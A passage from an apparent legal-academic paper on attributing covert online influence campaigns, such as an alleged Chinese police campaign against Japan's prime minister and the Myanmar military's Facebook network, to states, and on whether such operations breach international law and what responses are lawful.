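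Criminal charges identify people and their employer, which OpenAI's report does not. But American prosecutors need only probable cause to bring a criminal complaint, a much lower standard than a conviction requires. The charges were also made by a government that had its own dispute with China.

Even if true, Meta's finding and the charges show only what Chinese police officers had done before. They make it easier to believe that police ran the Takaichi campaign, but they do not identify who posted about Takaichi in October 2025. Japan would use them to argue from a series of connected facts, the kind of reasoning the ICJ accepted in *Corfu Channel*, and would still need a fact that tied this campaign to a police unit.

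### The Myanmar military's Facebook pages

The International Court of Justice's full judgment in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) deals with a military's use of social media. Paragraphs 161 to 168 concern what the judges called the "Facebook military network". According to Solomon (2026), *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar’s Genocide. What About Facebook?*, the court examined 43 pages run by or linked to the Myanmar military. The page of the commander-in-chief's office had about 2.9 million followers. Between July and December 2017, 36 of the pages published more than 10,000 items of hate speech, some of which called the Rohingya animals or a threat to the survival of Buddhism.

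The number of pages and the dates match those in IIMM's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024). Meta had removed all 43 pages in August 2018, six for their connection with human rights violations and 37 because they misrepresented who was behind them and engaged in "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", Meta's term for networks that deceive people about their identity. The United Nations investigators then did their own analysis and found that the pages often shared creators, administrators or editors, and often posted from the same IP addresses. The same material also appeared on several pages, sometimes within minutes. According to The Jakarta Post's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024), the investigators called the network "clandestine".

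Ordinary Facebook users cannot see who administers a page or which IP address it posts from, so the investigators' best evidence must have come, directly or indirectly, from Facebook's records. This means that investigators with no stake in Meta's reputation examined technical data and explained how it connected the pages to the military. Nobody outside OpenAI has publicly done the same for the February 2026 finding.

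In addition to the records, five people connected the network to the army in a press account carried by Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Myanmar military were prime operatives behind systemic highly secretive Facebook campaign*. They asked for anonymity because they feared for their safety. They described hundreds of military personnel who worked in shifts from bases near the capital, created fake accounts and celebrity pages, and timed their posts to reach the largest audience. Maryknoll Magazine's *International Court* (2026) reports that The Gambia's lawyers made a similar allegation about hundreds of operatives at the January 2026 hearings. This was a party's argument, so it does not show that the judges accepted the number.

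Meta also contributed evidence directly. An observer of the hearings told TRT World that an affidavit from a senior Meta executive confirmed the removal of several pages, including army chief Min Aung Hlaing's, for promoting hatred and violence. An affidavit is better evidence than a blog post because a named person swears to it. But it proves what Meta did and why, and identifying who ran the hidden pages required the technical analysis.

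It is hard to tell exactly how much that analysis influenced the judges. The Gambia drew on it for its allegations about Facebook, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect. IIMM supplied nine analytical reports, including the one on Facebook. It says the court gave considerable weight to six of them, but does not name the six.

The court treated the military's hate speech, including its use of Facebook, as part of the circumstantial evidence of genocidal intent. Solomon quotes its finding that the campaign and a history of discriminatory laws "created an atmosphere that was conducive to the violence". The court accepted that the posts encouraged hatred and violence, but it rejected the incitement claim because it was not satisfied that the people who wrote them intended to destroy the Rohingya or had directly called for genocide. Proof of who ran the pages did not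 settle whether the posts incited genocide.

A claimant in an ordinary influence case would find attribution harder. Some of the 43 pages were openly official, so investigators could start from a known military page and follow shared administrators to the hidden ones. The accounts that attacked Takaichi had no public connection to a police force. The Myanmar network was also part of a much larger case against the army, so nobody had to prove state involvement from Facebook evidence alone.

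### The Gambia's attempt to obtain Facebook's records

The Gambia also tried to get evidence from Facebook through the American courts. American federal courts can order a person or company to produce evidence for a foreign or international tribunal. The Taipei Times (2021) reported that The Gambia wanted the data for its case at the ICJ. Facebook had rejected the request more than a year earlier.

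In September 2021 a magistrate judge in Washington ordered Facebook to give The Gambia access to deleted posts in which Myanmar officials had promoted hatred of the Rohingya. Facebook had objected under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which restricts what service providers may disclose about their users' communications and has no general exception for a foreign government that is suing another one. A district judge later set the order aside, at least in part, so a claimant cannot count on getting a similar one.

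The Act is stricter about the contents of communications than about records such as IP addresses. Account records can do much to show that a group of Facebook pages has the same administrators. In the Takaichi case, however, the most useful evidence is probably in the prompts and the uploaded status reports, which look much more like contents. The Gambia's case did not raise the separate question of whether the 1986 Act covers conversations with a chatbot.

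A state might also obtain such material through a criminal investigation. American authorities can get it with a warrant and may pass it to a foreign prosecutor who asks for legal assistance. Japan could therefore have a better chance of seeing the status reports if its police opened a case about the forged identities than if its foreign ministry wrote to OpenAI. However, the United States might refuse to co-operate for reasons unconnected with the evidence.

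### Objections to relying on company reports

The most serious objection is that outsiders cannot check the data. Smith and colleagues complain that platforms announce who was behind a network without providing the technical evidence, and that each platform sees only the activity on its own service. Outside researchers have also lost access to much platform data since 2024, so they are less able to test what companies publish.

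Companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy. A full account of how OpenAI recognises an operator would help future operators avoid detection, and publishing conversations can expose the dissidents they mention. But these reasons don't make up for the missing evidence. If a court weighed the February report as the ICJ weighed the United Nations reports on Myanmar, it would find little about how OpenAI made the link to the police.

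A company could allow a trusted body to examine its records in confidence. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM) shares material with a court only if the people who provided it consent, and removes details that could identify anyone at risk. No equivalent body has a mandate to examine influence operations on behalf of targeted states.

Companies also have their own interests. OpenAI needs data centres, and its June 2026 report, which exposed a covert campaign against them, described them as a foundation of American technological leadership. The report used the phrase "totalitarianism with AI characteristics" and presented OpenAI's own work as "democratic AI". The false claims about leaked data also targeted OpenAI's reputation. China could fairly point out that OpenAI was investigating and giving evidence in a case in which it was also an injured party.

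Yet OpenAI published several statements that did not suit its own interests. It wrote that neither campaign appeared to have gained much authentic engagement and that the public was already concerned about energy prices. It admitted that its own models had produced some of the posts, and that it could not identify the "Tech and Tariffs" users' institution. The ICJ's reasoning about officials' admissions against their own state supports giving these statements weight. A stronger worry is that a company decides which operations to investigate and announce. Its reports are therefore poor evidence of which countries run most operations, but that does not make its account of a particular operation false.

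Somebody could also have planted the evidence to incriminate another state, in what is called a false flag. An impostor could easily write in Simplified Chinese and use police vocabulary. They could even have launched the hashtag against Takaichi and then described it to ChatGPT in a fake status report.

A foreign impostor would have had to keep up a detailed series of reports in the hope that OpenAI would read them, and prepare an X account by insulting Teacher Li ten months before using it against Takaichi. An intelligence service could have done this, but a simpler explanation is that an official wanted help with office work. A contractor who exaggerated is a more realistic alternative than a foreign impostor, and the published evidence does much less to rule out that possibility.

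In *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (2020), the American law professor Kristen Eichensehr argued that international law should require a state that publicly attributes a cyberattack to another state to give enough evidence for others to cross-check or corroborate the accusation. Her proposal concerns governments and hacking, but it is also a sensible test for company reports because it does not require them to disclose everything. Independent researchers could search for the hashtag, compare the account dates and look up the website, but they had no similar way to check the statement that the user was associated with the police.

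A government that repeats a company's finding would have the same problem. If Japan accused China on the basis of OpenAI's report alone, its accusation would be no easier to check than the report.

### Which standard of proof the reports meet

OpenAI's February 2026 report alone could support a prima facie case that Chinese police were behind the campaign against Takaichi. It names the type of institution, describes conduct that would fall under Article 4 and offers some evidence that others can check. If China did not respond, a tribunal applying this low standard could accept the claim for the time being. If the tribunal trusts OpenAI's description of the prompts, the report also makes it more likely than not that the user had inside knowledge of the campaign.

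"Tech and Tariffs" does not support even a prima facie case against the Chinese state, because OpenAI identified neither an employer nor a client.

With Meta's finding and the American charges added, the claim about Takaichi probably meets the preponderance-of-evidence standard. Two other investigators had already linked similar campaigns to Chinese police, which makes police involvement a better explanation than the alternatives. This assumes that OpenAI did not simply adopt Meta's conclusion. If it did, the two companies' findings count as little more than one.

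That still falls short of the "convincing evidence" standard from *Nicaragua*. To meet it, Japan would need the status reports themselves, a witness from OpenAI who could explain where they came from, and evidence that the user or the people posting worked for the police. The reports would be useful if genuine, because somebody close to the events would have written them at the time for a superior rather than a court. A platform's records might show that the posting accounts shared an IP address with a known police account, as IIMM's analysis did for the Myanmar pages.

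Fully conclusive evidence is possible in principle, but a company's published report is very unlikely to provide it. Even OpenAI's complete records would show only what happened inside ChatGPT.

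## Whether a covert campaign breaks international law

If Japan obtained the status reports and a staff list, and proved that Chinese police ran the campaign against Takaichi, the posts would be China's conduct. Japan would still have to name an obligation that the posts breached. No general treaty bans covert influence operations as such. Governments mostly rely on the customary ban on intervention and on respect for sovereignty, but they disagree about what counts as intervention and whether sovereignty is a separate rule.

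### Matters a state may decide for itself

The ICJ set out the rule on non-intervention in *Nicaragua*, the 1986 case about American support for the contras. An intervention is unlawful if it meets two conditions. It must concern a matter the other state is entitled to decide freely, such as its political, economic, social and cultural system or its foreign policy. It must also use "methods of coercion" to affect that decision. The court called coercion the "very essence" of a prohibited intervention.

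A state's *domaine réservé*, or reserved domain, is the set of matters it may decide freely. The ICJ's predecessor held in 1923 that the extent of this domain depends on how international relations develop, and it has shrunk as states have made treaties on trade, migration, the climate and much else. On a strict reading, the states that co-operate most would have the least protection. The Leiden University doctoral thesis *International law and the challenge of disinformation* (Smulders, 2026) cites a more sensible approach from Marko Milanovic, who would include in the domain any matter on which international law leaves the state some discretion.

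On that approach, the first condition, that the operation concern a matter within a state's reserved domain, is easy to meet. Japan is free to choose its prime minister, and the United States is free to decide how it supplies electricity to data centres. Some scholars object that platforms such as X perform no sovereign function, so nothing that happens on them can fall within the reserved domain. But the rule protects the state's decision, regardless of where the posts appear. Most disputes about influence operations are therefore about whether they are coercive.

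### Rival readings of coercion

No treaty defines coercion. Milanovic, in *Revisiting Coercion as an Element of Prohibited Intervention in International Law* (2023), distinguishes two models. In one, which he calls coercion as extortion, a state threatens or inflicts harm to extract a concession. The Netherlands similarly describes coercion as compelling a state to do something it would not do voluntarily. Singapore gives the example of cyber-attacks on its infrastructure meant to force its government to take or abandon a course of action.

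A covert influence operation rarely fits this model, because a blackmailer has to tell the victim what to do. If nobody in Tokyo knows that China is behind a set of memes, nobody can give in to China because of them. But disinformation can support an open threat. In Smulders's example, a state threatens a nuclear attack unless its neighbour surrenders territory, and backs up the threat with fabricated footage of military preparations.

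Milanovic's other model is coercion as control, in which one state materially deprives another of the ability to control its own choices. This can happen without any demand, as when a state secretly alters the vote count in a foreign election and so takes the choice of government away from the voters. Suella Braverman, then Britain's attorney general, endorsed a reading of this kind in 2022, arguing that disruptive cyber operations might be coercive even if nobody could identify a specific thing the victim had been forced to do. Australia and New Zealand also describe coercion as a loss of control.

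*International Law and Cyberspace* (Visek, 2024), a survey of national positions by a senior State Department lawyer, finds that most states seem to agree that a state can commit a prohibited intervention by interfering with another state's ability to hold an election or by altering the results. Poland adds the example of stopping a parliament that meets online from voting on a law.

Scholars disagree about whether a state also loses control when someone deceives its voters. The international lawyer Nicholas Tsagourias thinks it can. In his view, the rule primarily protects the people and the process by which they form their political will, and protects the government only because its authority comes from them. The political scientist Joseph Nye similarly argues that manipulation becomes coercive when it is so deceptive that it destroys voluntary choice. By contrast, Marco Roscini writes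 that false information may influence a decision but does not bend or replace the will of the person making it.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* supports Roscini by distinguishing coercion from persuasion, criticism and propaganda, which influence a state's choices without compelling them. The first edition, published in 2013, went further by giving the manipulation of public opinion on the eve of an election, including by spreading false news, as an example of prohibited intervention.

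Whether a covert campaign breaks international law depends largely on what the lie is about. A voter who believes a false story about a candidate can still vote, though on bad information, while one who wrongly believes that polling day is tomorrow loses the chance to vote for the candidate they have chosen. Milanovic and Michael Schmitt consider it coercive to announce falsely that a hospital has stopped taking COVID-19 patients, if the announcement is designed to make part of the state's crisis plan fail and does so. They compare this to altering a vote count. The comparison fits false voting instructions even better, because they also keep valid votes from being counted.

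States have taken a range of positions on disinformation, which Smulders and Visek collect.

| State | What it has said about disinformation and intervention |
|---|---|
| Austria (2024) | A large campaign alleging government corruption is unlawful if it leads the government to resign |
| Costa Rica (2023) | Hostile propaganda, false news and electoral disinformation can be coercive |
| Czech Republic (2024) | Propaganda, influence, criticism and persuasion are generally not intervention by themselves |
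| Germany (2021) | A campaign may qualify if it seriously erodes trust in the political process, for example by dissuading large groups from voting |
| Iran (2020) | Engineering public opinion on the eve of an election is "gross intervention" |
| New Zealand (2020) | A prolonged, co-ordinated campaign may qualify if it significantly undermines public health efforts in a pandemic |
| Poland (2022) | Wide-scale, targeted disinformation may qualify, particularly if it results in civil unrest |

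Costa Rica and Iran come closest to treating deceptive persuasion as coercion in itself. Visek reads the German and New Zealand positions as requiring concrete consequences that affect the state's ability to act freely. Austria's example of a government resigning over a scandal is surprisingly broad, because resigning is still a decision. But Austria also says the campaign must aim to compel the other state to change its behaviour involuntarily, so the example probably doesn't cover every false allegation that damages a government.

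The control reading is the most persuasive of these, provided it focuses on what a state or its voters are able to do. It explains why changing a vote count is unlawful even though nobody makes a demand. Extending it to everything that misleads voters would nearly erase the distinction between coercion and influence, on which the ICJ based the rule.

### Secrecy, falsehood and scale

Schmitt has suggested that Russia's covert trolling before the 2016 American election arguably deprived voters of their freedom of choice, because they could not fairly evaluate what they were reading. They might have ignored the posts if they had known that a Russian company wrote them. Steven Wheatley, another international lawyer, would presume coercion when a state uses networks of invented people, since it clearly wants to manipulate a domestic debate while hiding its involvement.

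Ohlin (2017), in *Did Russian Cyber Interference in the 2016 Election Violate International Law?*, was more doubtful, noting that the campaign may have lacked the coercion that the usual definition requires. Ohlin later wrote that deception and coercion differ. Fake identities are good evidence that a state meant to deceive, but they do not show that its readers lost the ability to decide. People also judge information by much more than its source. An American who learned that a complaint about electricity prices came from China might distrust the writer, but could still check the complaint against their own bill.

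Most of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* experts thought that a state's intervention can be unlawful even if the victim does not know about it. Milanovic points out that it would make no sense to exempt the most successful operations just because nobody detected them.

Falsehood matters in a similar way. In writing about foreign broadcasts, Maziar Jamnejad and Michael Wood think that deliberately false material intended to produce dissent or encourage insurgents probably breaches the rule, while factual and neutral material probably does not, whatever its effect. Many influence operations mix truth and falsehood. The data-centre accounts, for example, used false identities but linked to genuine news stories about electricity prices.

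Lawyers also disagree about whether scale matters. Ohlin argues that coercion depends on an operation's method rather than its size. Others would require a minimum scale. Gary Corn, an American lawyer, adapts a 1950s test based on how important the affected interests are, how badly the act affects them and how many people it affects. The more important the interest, the smaller the effect he would require, so an election would receive more protection than most other public business. Smulders would also consider how vulnerable the targeted state is, since a campaign that a rich democracy can expose and correct may do much more damage in a country with fragile institutions.

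Ohlin is right that an argument does not become coercion by reaching more readers. Scale can still matter, though, when the method can take control away from a state. A foreign agency that tricks three people into missing an election has cheated three voters, but if it tricks 300,000, the state can no longer be said to control who takes part in its election.

### How much covert persuasion changes minds

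People who think covert persuasion can coerce a population usually assume it is powerful. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested one form of it in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and had registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota use it for four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for another eight weeks.

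The researchers secretly instructed one group's chatbot to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever this fit naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against each user's view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers normally vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. When the researchers treated a question about a payment of $1,500 a month as a referendum, the covert chatbot shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the covert effect ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so on this measure it could not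 be distinguished from no effect.

The chatbot had few chances to persuade people about basic income. The researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, but after five weeks the subject had come up for only a third of the covert group. The researchers then added suggested topics and an economic news story to the site, which raised the share to 60 per cent by the end. Even then, the people the chatbot was meant to persuade to support basic income averaged three conversations that mentioned it.

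The experiment is only indirect evidence about fake accounts. An operator with fake accounts can raise any subject at any time, but has to find readers. In the Rybar case, the tweet with over 150,000 views came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the one with 57 views came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that follower count probably mattered more than the use of AI. Basic income is also less familiar than most election issues, and a campaign that repeats a lie about a candidate might work differently.

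Still, the results count against measuring coercion by how many minds a campaign changes. The open conversation changed far more minds, although it hid much less from its participants. By that measure, a foreign ambassador who gave a persuasive speech would be more coercive than a troll farm whose posts nobody read. A shift of 1 point could decide a close election, but the ambassador's speech could also decide one.

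### Campaigns that fail

The African Union and Costa Rica both say that an attempt at intervention is unlawful even if it fails. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* experts agreed that failure makes no difference. The ICJ's wording supports this view because it refers to methods of coercion and to acting "with a view to" coercion, not to a successful result. Harriet Moynihan, a British international lawyer, compares a failed intervention to a use of force that misses its target, which is still a use of force.

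Others argue that a campaign must have a coercive effect to breach the rule. Henning Lahmann writes that a campaign against a state's pandemic measures would have no such effect if nobody noticed it. The United States has not decided whether coercion has to succeed. Its defence department's top lawyer raised the question in 2023, and Visek still listed it as open a year later.

Moynihan's comparison to a missile that misses is convincing, but it covers only attempts that could have coerced someone. The missile could have destroyed its target, but a mocking cartoon would not have forced Japan to do anything even if the whole country had seen it. Smulders would therefore ask how likely an operation was, when it began, to undermine the state's free choice, judging by its scale, reach and intensity.

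The claimant also has to prove that the state intended to coerce. It will rarely have a written statement of that intention, so it may have to rely on the campaign's timing, cost and use of false identities. Wheatley suggests asking whether a reasonable observer would conclude that the state meant to leave its audience without a meaningful choice, which would clear most states that want to win an argument.

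### Whether sovereignty is a rule

If respect for sovereignty is a rule in its own right, acts that are offensive to another state can be unlawful even if they don't coerce it. The British government says that sovereignty is a general principle behind other rules, such as non-intervention, and is not a clear enough basis for a separate prohibition on cyber operations. In April 2024, Visek described the United Kingdom as the only state to have denied that sovereignty is a rule in cyberspace.

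Most states that have stated a position disagree with Britain, and some good cases support them. In 1927, the ICJ's predecessor said that a state may not exercise its power "in any form" in another state's territory unless a rule permits it. The ICJ later found that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping the Corfu Channel for mines, and that American flights over Nicaragua had violated Nicaragua's. It did not have to find coercion in either case. Britain can reply that these cases involved ships and aircraft and have little bearing on somebody who posts on a website from another country.

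Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, sorts governments into three camps:

- France and the African Union treat any unauthorised access to computer systems in another state as a violation.
- Japan and most Western states accept the rule but require physical damage, a loss of functionality or interference with governmental functions.
- Britain rejects a separate rule for now, while the United States says that remote operations may be unlawful in some circumstances without saying that sovereignty is the reason.

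Kurosaki explains these positions partly by self-interest. States with strong intelligence services want freedom to enter foreign networks, while states that are mainly targets want protection. But the British position is less permissive than it sounds, because Braverman's broad account of coercion covers some operations that other governments would call violations of sovereignty. Lahmann adds that even if sovereignty is only a principle, it produces more specific rules that protect a state's territory and political independence.

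Even the strictest version of the rule does not cover most influence operations. An operator who opens an account on X has not broken into anything. Using a false name may break the platform's rules, but if that made access unauthorised, a diplomat with an anonymous account would violate the host state's sovereignty by logging in. The African Union more likely had hacking in mind. Posts also rarely cause physical harm, though Lahmann gives the example of a false health claim that persuades people to swallow a poisonous "remedy". The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* concludes that propaganda generally does not violate sovereignty.

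### Inherently governmental functions

A state can also violate another state's sovereignty without causing physical effects, by interfering with or usurping its inherently governmental functions, which are activities that only a state is entitled to carry out. International law has no complete list of these functions, but common examples are holding elections, collecting taxes, enforcing the law, managing crises and conducting diplomacy. Commercial activities do not count even if a state carries them out, but a governmental function still counts if the state hires a company to perform it.

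A foreign state interferes with a government function when it hampers the target state in performing it, and usurps the function when it performs it in the target state's place. For example, a foreign agency that jams the tax office's website interferes with tax collection, while an agency that sends out its own tax demands usurps it. A claim of interference usually requires evidence that the target state's work was disrupted, whereas a claim of usurpation can rest on what the foreign state did.

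States have not agreed on how serious interference must be to break international law. Canada considers the scope, scale, impact and severity of the disruption, including to governmental functions. Smulders proposes asking which function the disinformation affects, whether it targets decision-makers or the general public, and when and on what scale it appears. Under this approach, a single false story would never be enough. These are proposals for developing the law, and Smulders accepts that current law does not clearly contain such a threshold.

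### Propaganda, self-determination and human rights

Governments tried to restrict foreign propaganda long before the internet. A 1936 treaty dealt with international broadcasting, and in 1949 the United Nations General Assembly called on states not to foment civil strife in other countries. In 1963, the lawyers John Whitton and Arthur Larson described the duty not to spread subversive propaganda in peacetime as one of the most firmly established in international law. By this they meant propaganda that incites revolt or civil strife, not everything a government says to influence people abroad.

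In a 1981 declaration, the General Assembly condemned hostile propaganda and told states to combat false news that could be seen as interference. But 22 states, led by Western governments, voted against the declaration, and it does not reflect customary law. States have continued to use both true and false propaganda during foreign elections, which makes it hard to argue that they believe the law forbids all of it. The narrower ban on inciting revolt is better established. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* says that propaganda designed to incite civil unrest would probably be a prohibited intervention.

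Self-determination, the right of a people to choose its own political status, might let a claimant avoid the coercion requirement. Ohlin considers it the best basis for dealing with foreign interference in elections. He argues that if outsiders secretly take part, the result partly reflects their will instead of the voters'. In 1989, the General Assembly declared by 113 votes to 23 that outside attempts to sway national elections violate the principles of the United Nations Charter. The self-determination argument describes the harm well, but how much foreign influence would breach the right is hard to define, because every electorate hears from foreign governments, broadcasters and companies. Lawyers also still disagree about whether the right protects the people of an independent state from a deceptive campaign.

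Human rights law protects the right to hold opinions without interference and the right to vote in genuine elections. Because these rights belong to individuals, they could help a dissident harassed by a foreign police force. But the main treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, requires a state to respect the rights of people in its territory and subject to its jurisdiction. A person in California who receives abuse from a police unit in China is not obviously within China's jurisdiction.

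The main objection to a broad ban on influence operations also rests on human rights. Like the Czech Republic, Visek is cautious about classifying propaganda as intervention, because repressive governments could use the idea to justify censorship. China and Russia already cite the 1981 declaration to support their claims to extensive control over what people in their countries read online. If foreign persuasion were unlawful in itself, China could object to the Chinese service of Voice of America, which the American government funds.

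A ban limited to covert campaigns would not cover Voice of America, which does not hide who it is. But somebody would have to decide which anonymous accounts belonged to a foreign state, and a government that wanted to silence its critics could use that power against them. A rule against misdirecting voters or impersonating officials carries less of this risk, because a government can apply it without deciding which political opinions are acceptable.

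### The Takaichi memes and the data-centre comments

OpenAI found memes that showed Takaichi at an invented secret meeting with the representative of a nationalist group, and others complaining about American beef taking over the Japanese market. The most popular meme it found on the art site Pixiv had 108 views. Later posts attacked her for suggesting that Japan might offer military help if China attacked Taiwan.

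The memes dealt with Japan's leadership and foreign policy, so they meet the first condition for intervention. But they contained no demand, and they did not stop Japanese voters, politicians or officials from doing anything. Japan's best argument would be that the doctored picture and the fake accounts deceived the public about its prime minister. That might work under Costa Rica's position, but most of the other positions would require much more. The tiny audience further weakens the claim, though the ridicule would not have been coercive even with a larger audience.

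A claim that the campaign violated Japan's sovereignty would also probably fail, because mocking a prime minister does not prevent her government from performing any of its functions. The plan to email politicians complaints from fake foreign residents is potentially more serious, because it targeted decision-makers directly. If thousands of forged complaints had overwhelmed a public consultation on immigration, Japan could argue that China had interfered with its lawmaking. OpenAI describes the emails as part of the plan but does not report that anyone sent them.

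The comments on American data centres are an even weaker basis for a claim. The accounts argued that ordinary households were paying for AI companies' electricity, an opinion many real Americans hold. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) reported that the campaign did not appear effective. OpenAI says the operators posed as Americans from various backgrounds, so a lawyer who accepted Wheatley's presumption about invented people could call the comments coercive. But Americans remained free to build data centres, block them or change how they pay for electricity, and the comments did not hamper any governmental function. Under the law as most states describe it, the campaign was probably lawful even if a provincial government ordered it.

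### False voting instructions

Suppose that on election day a foreign intelligence service sends text messages to 200,000 voters in districts that support the opposition. The messages appear to come from the election commission and say that voting has been extended until the next day because of a computer fault. Many recipients stay home.

Text messages that stop people from voting are a strong case of prohibited intervention, because they take part of the election out of the state's control rather than trying to change political opinions. Canada cites a cyber operation that disables an election commission, prevents a significant number of people from voting and ultimately influences the result. The text messages have much the same effect without anyone breaking into a computer. Germany's position also covers campaigns that dissuade large groups from voting, although Germany's concern is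 damage to trust in the political process.

Only the extortion reading is hard to apply, because the intelligence service demands nothing. If the commission corrected the message within five minutes and everybody voted, the African Union and Costa Rica would still treat the operation as unlawful, but it might be lawful under Lahmann's approach. The rule still ought to cover this kind of failed attempt because the messages, unlike the memes, could have taken away people's votes if they had worked.

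The messages would also interfere with the state's conduct of an election, which is an inherently governmental function. The claimant would have to show enough disruption to meet whatever threshold applied, and it may be hard to prove how many people stayed home because of the messages. The claim would be easier to prove if it focused on the foreign state issuing instructions in the election commission's name.

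### Posing as American officials

The user in the Takaichi case also described the warning that fake American immigration officials sent to a dissident apparently living in the United States, and the forged county court papers that operators presented to a platform.

These acts would be hard to call intervention. The warning may well have frightened the dissident, but it did not coerce the American government, which kept full control of its immigration policy. The United States would have to argue that it had lost control over how its immigration law applied to one person, and many states would consider that effect too small.

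Sovereignty is a much better basis for a claim. Only the United States is entitled to tell people, as an American immigration authority, that they have broken American law. If Chinese police posed as that authority to give such a warning, they usurped an American law enforcement function. The claim would be stronger if the operators had delivered the warning in person in the United States, because the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* experts also think a state violates sovereignty when its agents conduct operations on another state's territory.

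The United States would complain that a foreign government had pretended to exercise a power that belongs to the American state alone. This claim avoids most of the problems in the other three cases. The United States would not have to prove that the warning changed public opinion, deceived a large audience or affected an election. Nor would it have to argue that China is barred from criticising American policy or a dissident.

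China could reply that pretending to have a power is different from exercising it. A fake immigration officer cannot deport anyone, and the real immigration service could carry on as before. This is a reasonable argument against calling the warning interference, because nothing suggests it disrupted the service's work, but it is less convincing against usurpation. The operators wanted the dissident to obey them because they seemed to have official authority, and lacking real authority is what makes somebody a usurper. But no international court has decided a case like this, and Smulders thinks disinformation in general is unlikely to usurp another state's functions. Most disinformation does not involve giving somebody official orders.

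The forged court papers raise the same issue. Issuing court orders is part of the administration of justice, and a platform that obeyed a forged order would be carrying out a Chinese decision while believing that an American judge had made it. According to the user, the operators did not carry this attempt through, although the immigration warning did reach the dissident. Presenting the papers may itself have usurped the court's authority, but the claim would be stronger if the platform had acted on them.

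Both stories rest on what the user told ChatGPT, so the United States would need much better evidence, and a settled legal position of its own, before bringing either claim. China has championed "cyber sovereignty" since 2015, so it would find it awkward to argue that sovereignty gives other states no protection. But the United States has avoided saying that sovereignty is a rule that remote operations can break, partly because such a rule could restrict its own intelligence agencies. The United States would probably have to accept that rule to accuse China of usurping the authority of an American immigration officer.

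## What the targeted state may do in response

What a government must prove before responding to a covert campaign depends on the response. It can publish what it knows or expel a diplomat without settling the arguments about coercion and sovereignty or showing that another state is legally responsible. To suspend a treaty in response, it must show that the campaign was legally attributable to the other state and breached international law.

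### Exposure, account removal and prosecution

Exposing an influence operation is the easiest response to justify, because states have no general right to keep such operations secret. A government that exposes one can also withhold its evidence.

Companies can act on even less. OpenAI banned the account in the Takaichi case under its own terms of service, which apply to users whether or not they work for a state. It did not have to satisfy Article 4 or Article 8 before its investigator Ben Nimmo told reporters that the operation had "revealed a lot about China's strategy", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026).

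Prosecutors must prove that a particular person committed a crime under domestic law, but they don't have to prove that a state is responsible. In September 2024, the US Department of Justice seized 32 internet domains used by Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that copies the websites of real newspapers. On the same day, it charged two employees of the Russian broadcaster RT over the secret funding of a Tennessee company that published political videos.

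Proof of state responsibility can make a prosecution harder. Officials generally have immunity from foreign criminal courts for acts in their official capacity, and a claimant relying on Article 4 tries to establish that they acted in that capacity. Lawyers disagree about whether the immunity covers covert operations against the prosecuting state, and few courts have to decide because most of the accused stay in their own countries.

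### Retorsion

Retorsion is an unfriendly response that breaks no obligation, so it needs no legal justification. Under the 1961 treaty on diplomatic relations, for example, a host state may declare a diplomat unwelcome at any time without explaining why. Washington Examiner's *China’s all-out campaign against Japan includes AI warfare, blacklists, and WWII grievances* (2026) recalls that a Chinese diplomat threatened to cut off Takaichi's "filthy head". Japan did not need OpenAI's report to expel that diplomat.

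The United States used retorsion in December 2016, when it expelled 35 Russian officials after Russia interfered in that year's presidential election. Albania went further in September 2022 and broke off diplomatic relations with Iran over a cyberattack on Albanian government systems. States can also refuse visas, cancel official visits, stop voluntary aid or end joint projects, unless an agreement commits them to continue.

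### Where sanctions stop being retorsion

Sanctions are retorsion as long as the state imposing them has no legal duty to provide what it withholds. International law imposes no general duty to trade with other states or admit foreigners. But states often take on such duties by treaty, and a sanction that breaches a treaty needs a separate justification.

In May 1985 the United States imposed a general trade embargo on Nicaragua. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice did not regard the embargo as a breach of the customary rule on non-intervention, because a state without a treaty commitment can stop trading when it likes. But the court held that the embargo breached the two countries' 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce. In 2023 it found that American measures against the property of Iranian companies had breached a similar treaty with Iran.

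A travel ban on a troll farm's manager is usually lawful. So is freezing the manager's bank account, though an investment treaty, such as the one Japan and China have had since 1988, might protect the account. Freezing a foreign central bank's property also raises the problem of state immunity. A special tariff on the other country's goods would ordinarily breach World Trade Organization (WTO) rules if both countries are members, unless the exception for essential security interests applies. For measures outside wartime and the arms trade, that exception generally requires an emergency in international relations, and a few hundred fake accounts would be weak grounds for claiming one.

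The same questions apply to China's actions against Japan. The Washington Examiner reported that in February 2026 China banned exports of goods with military uses to 40 Japanese entities, citing Takaichi's plans to rearm. The ban is an unfriendly act that Japan has to tolerate if the WTO's security exception covers it. Otherwise, China needs another justification.

Some governments would prohibit much more. China has long argued that sanctions without UN Security Council approval are inherently unlawful. *Nicaragua* does not support a rule that broad, and China's own export bans are hard to reconcile with it.

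### How governments have responded to Russian campaigns

A government can accuse another state without making a legal claim, as Germany did over Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that spreads faked videos and invented witness statements through sham news sites. On 12 December 2025 the German foreign ministry summoned the Russian ambassador. Its spokesman said Russia had used the campaign to try to influence and destabilise the federal election of February 2025 and Germany's internal affairs.

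The ministry's accusation was about as direct as a political attribution can be, and "internal affairs" is a term from the rule on non-intervention. But the ministry did not accuse Russia of violating that rule or say that the campaign was coercive. It promised "countermeasures", mainly support for new European sanctions on individuals. Such sanctions are retorsion unless they break a duty owed to Russia, so Germany did not need to claim that Russia had violated the rule to justify them.

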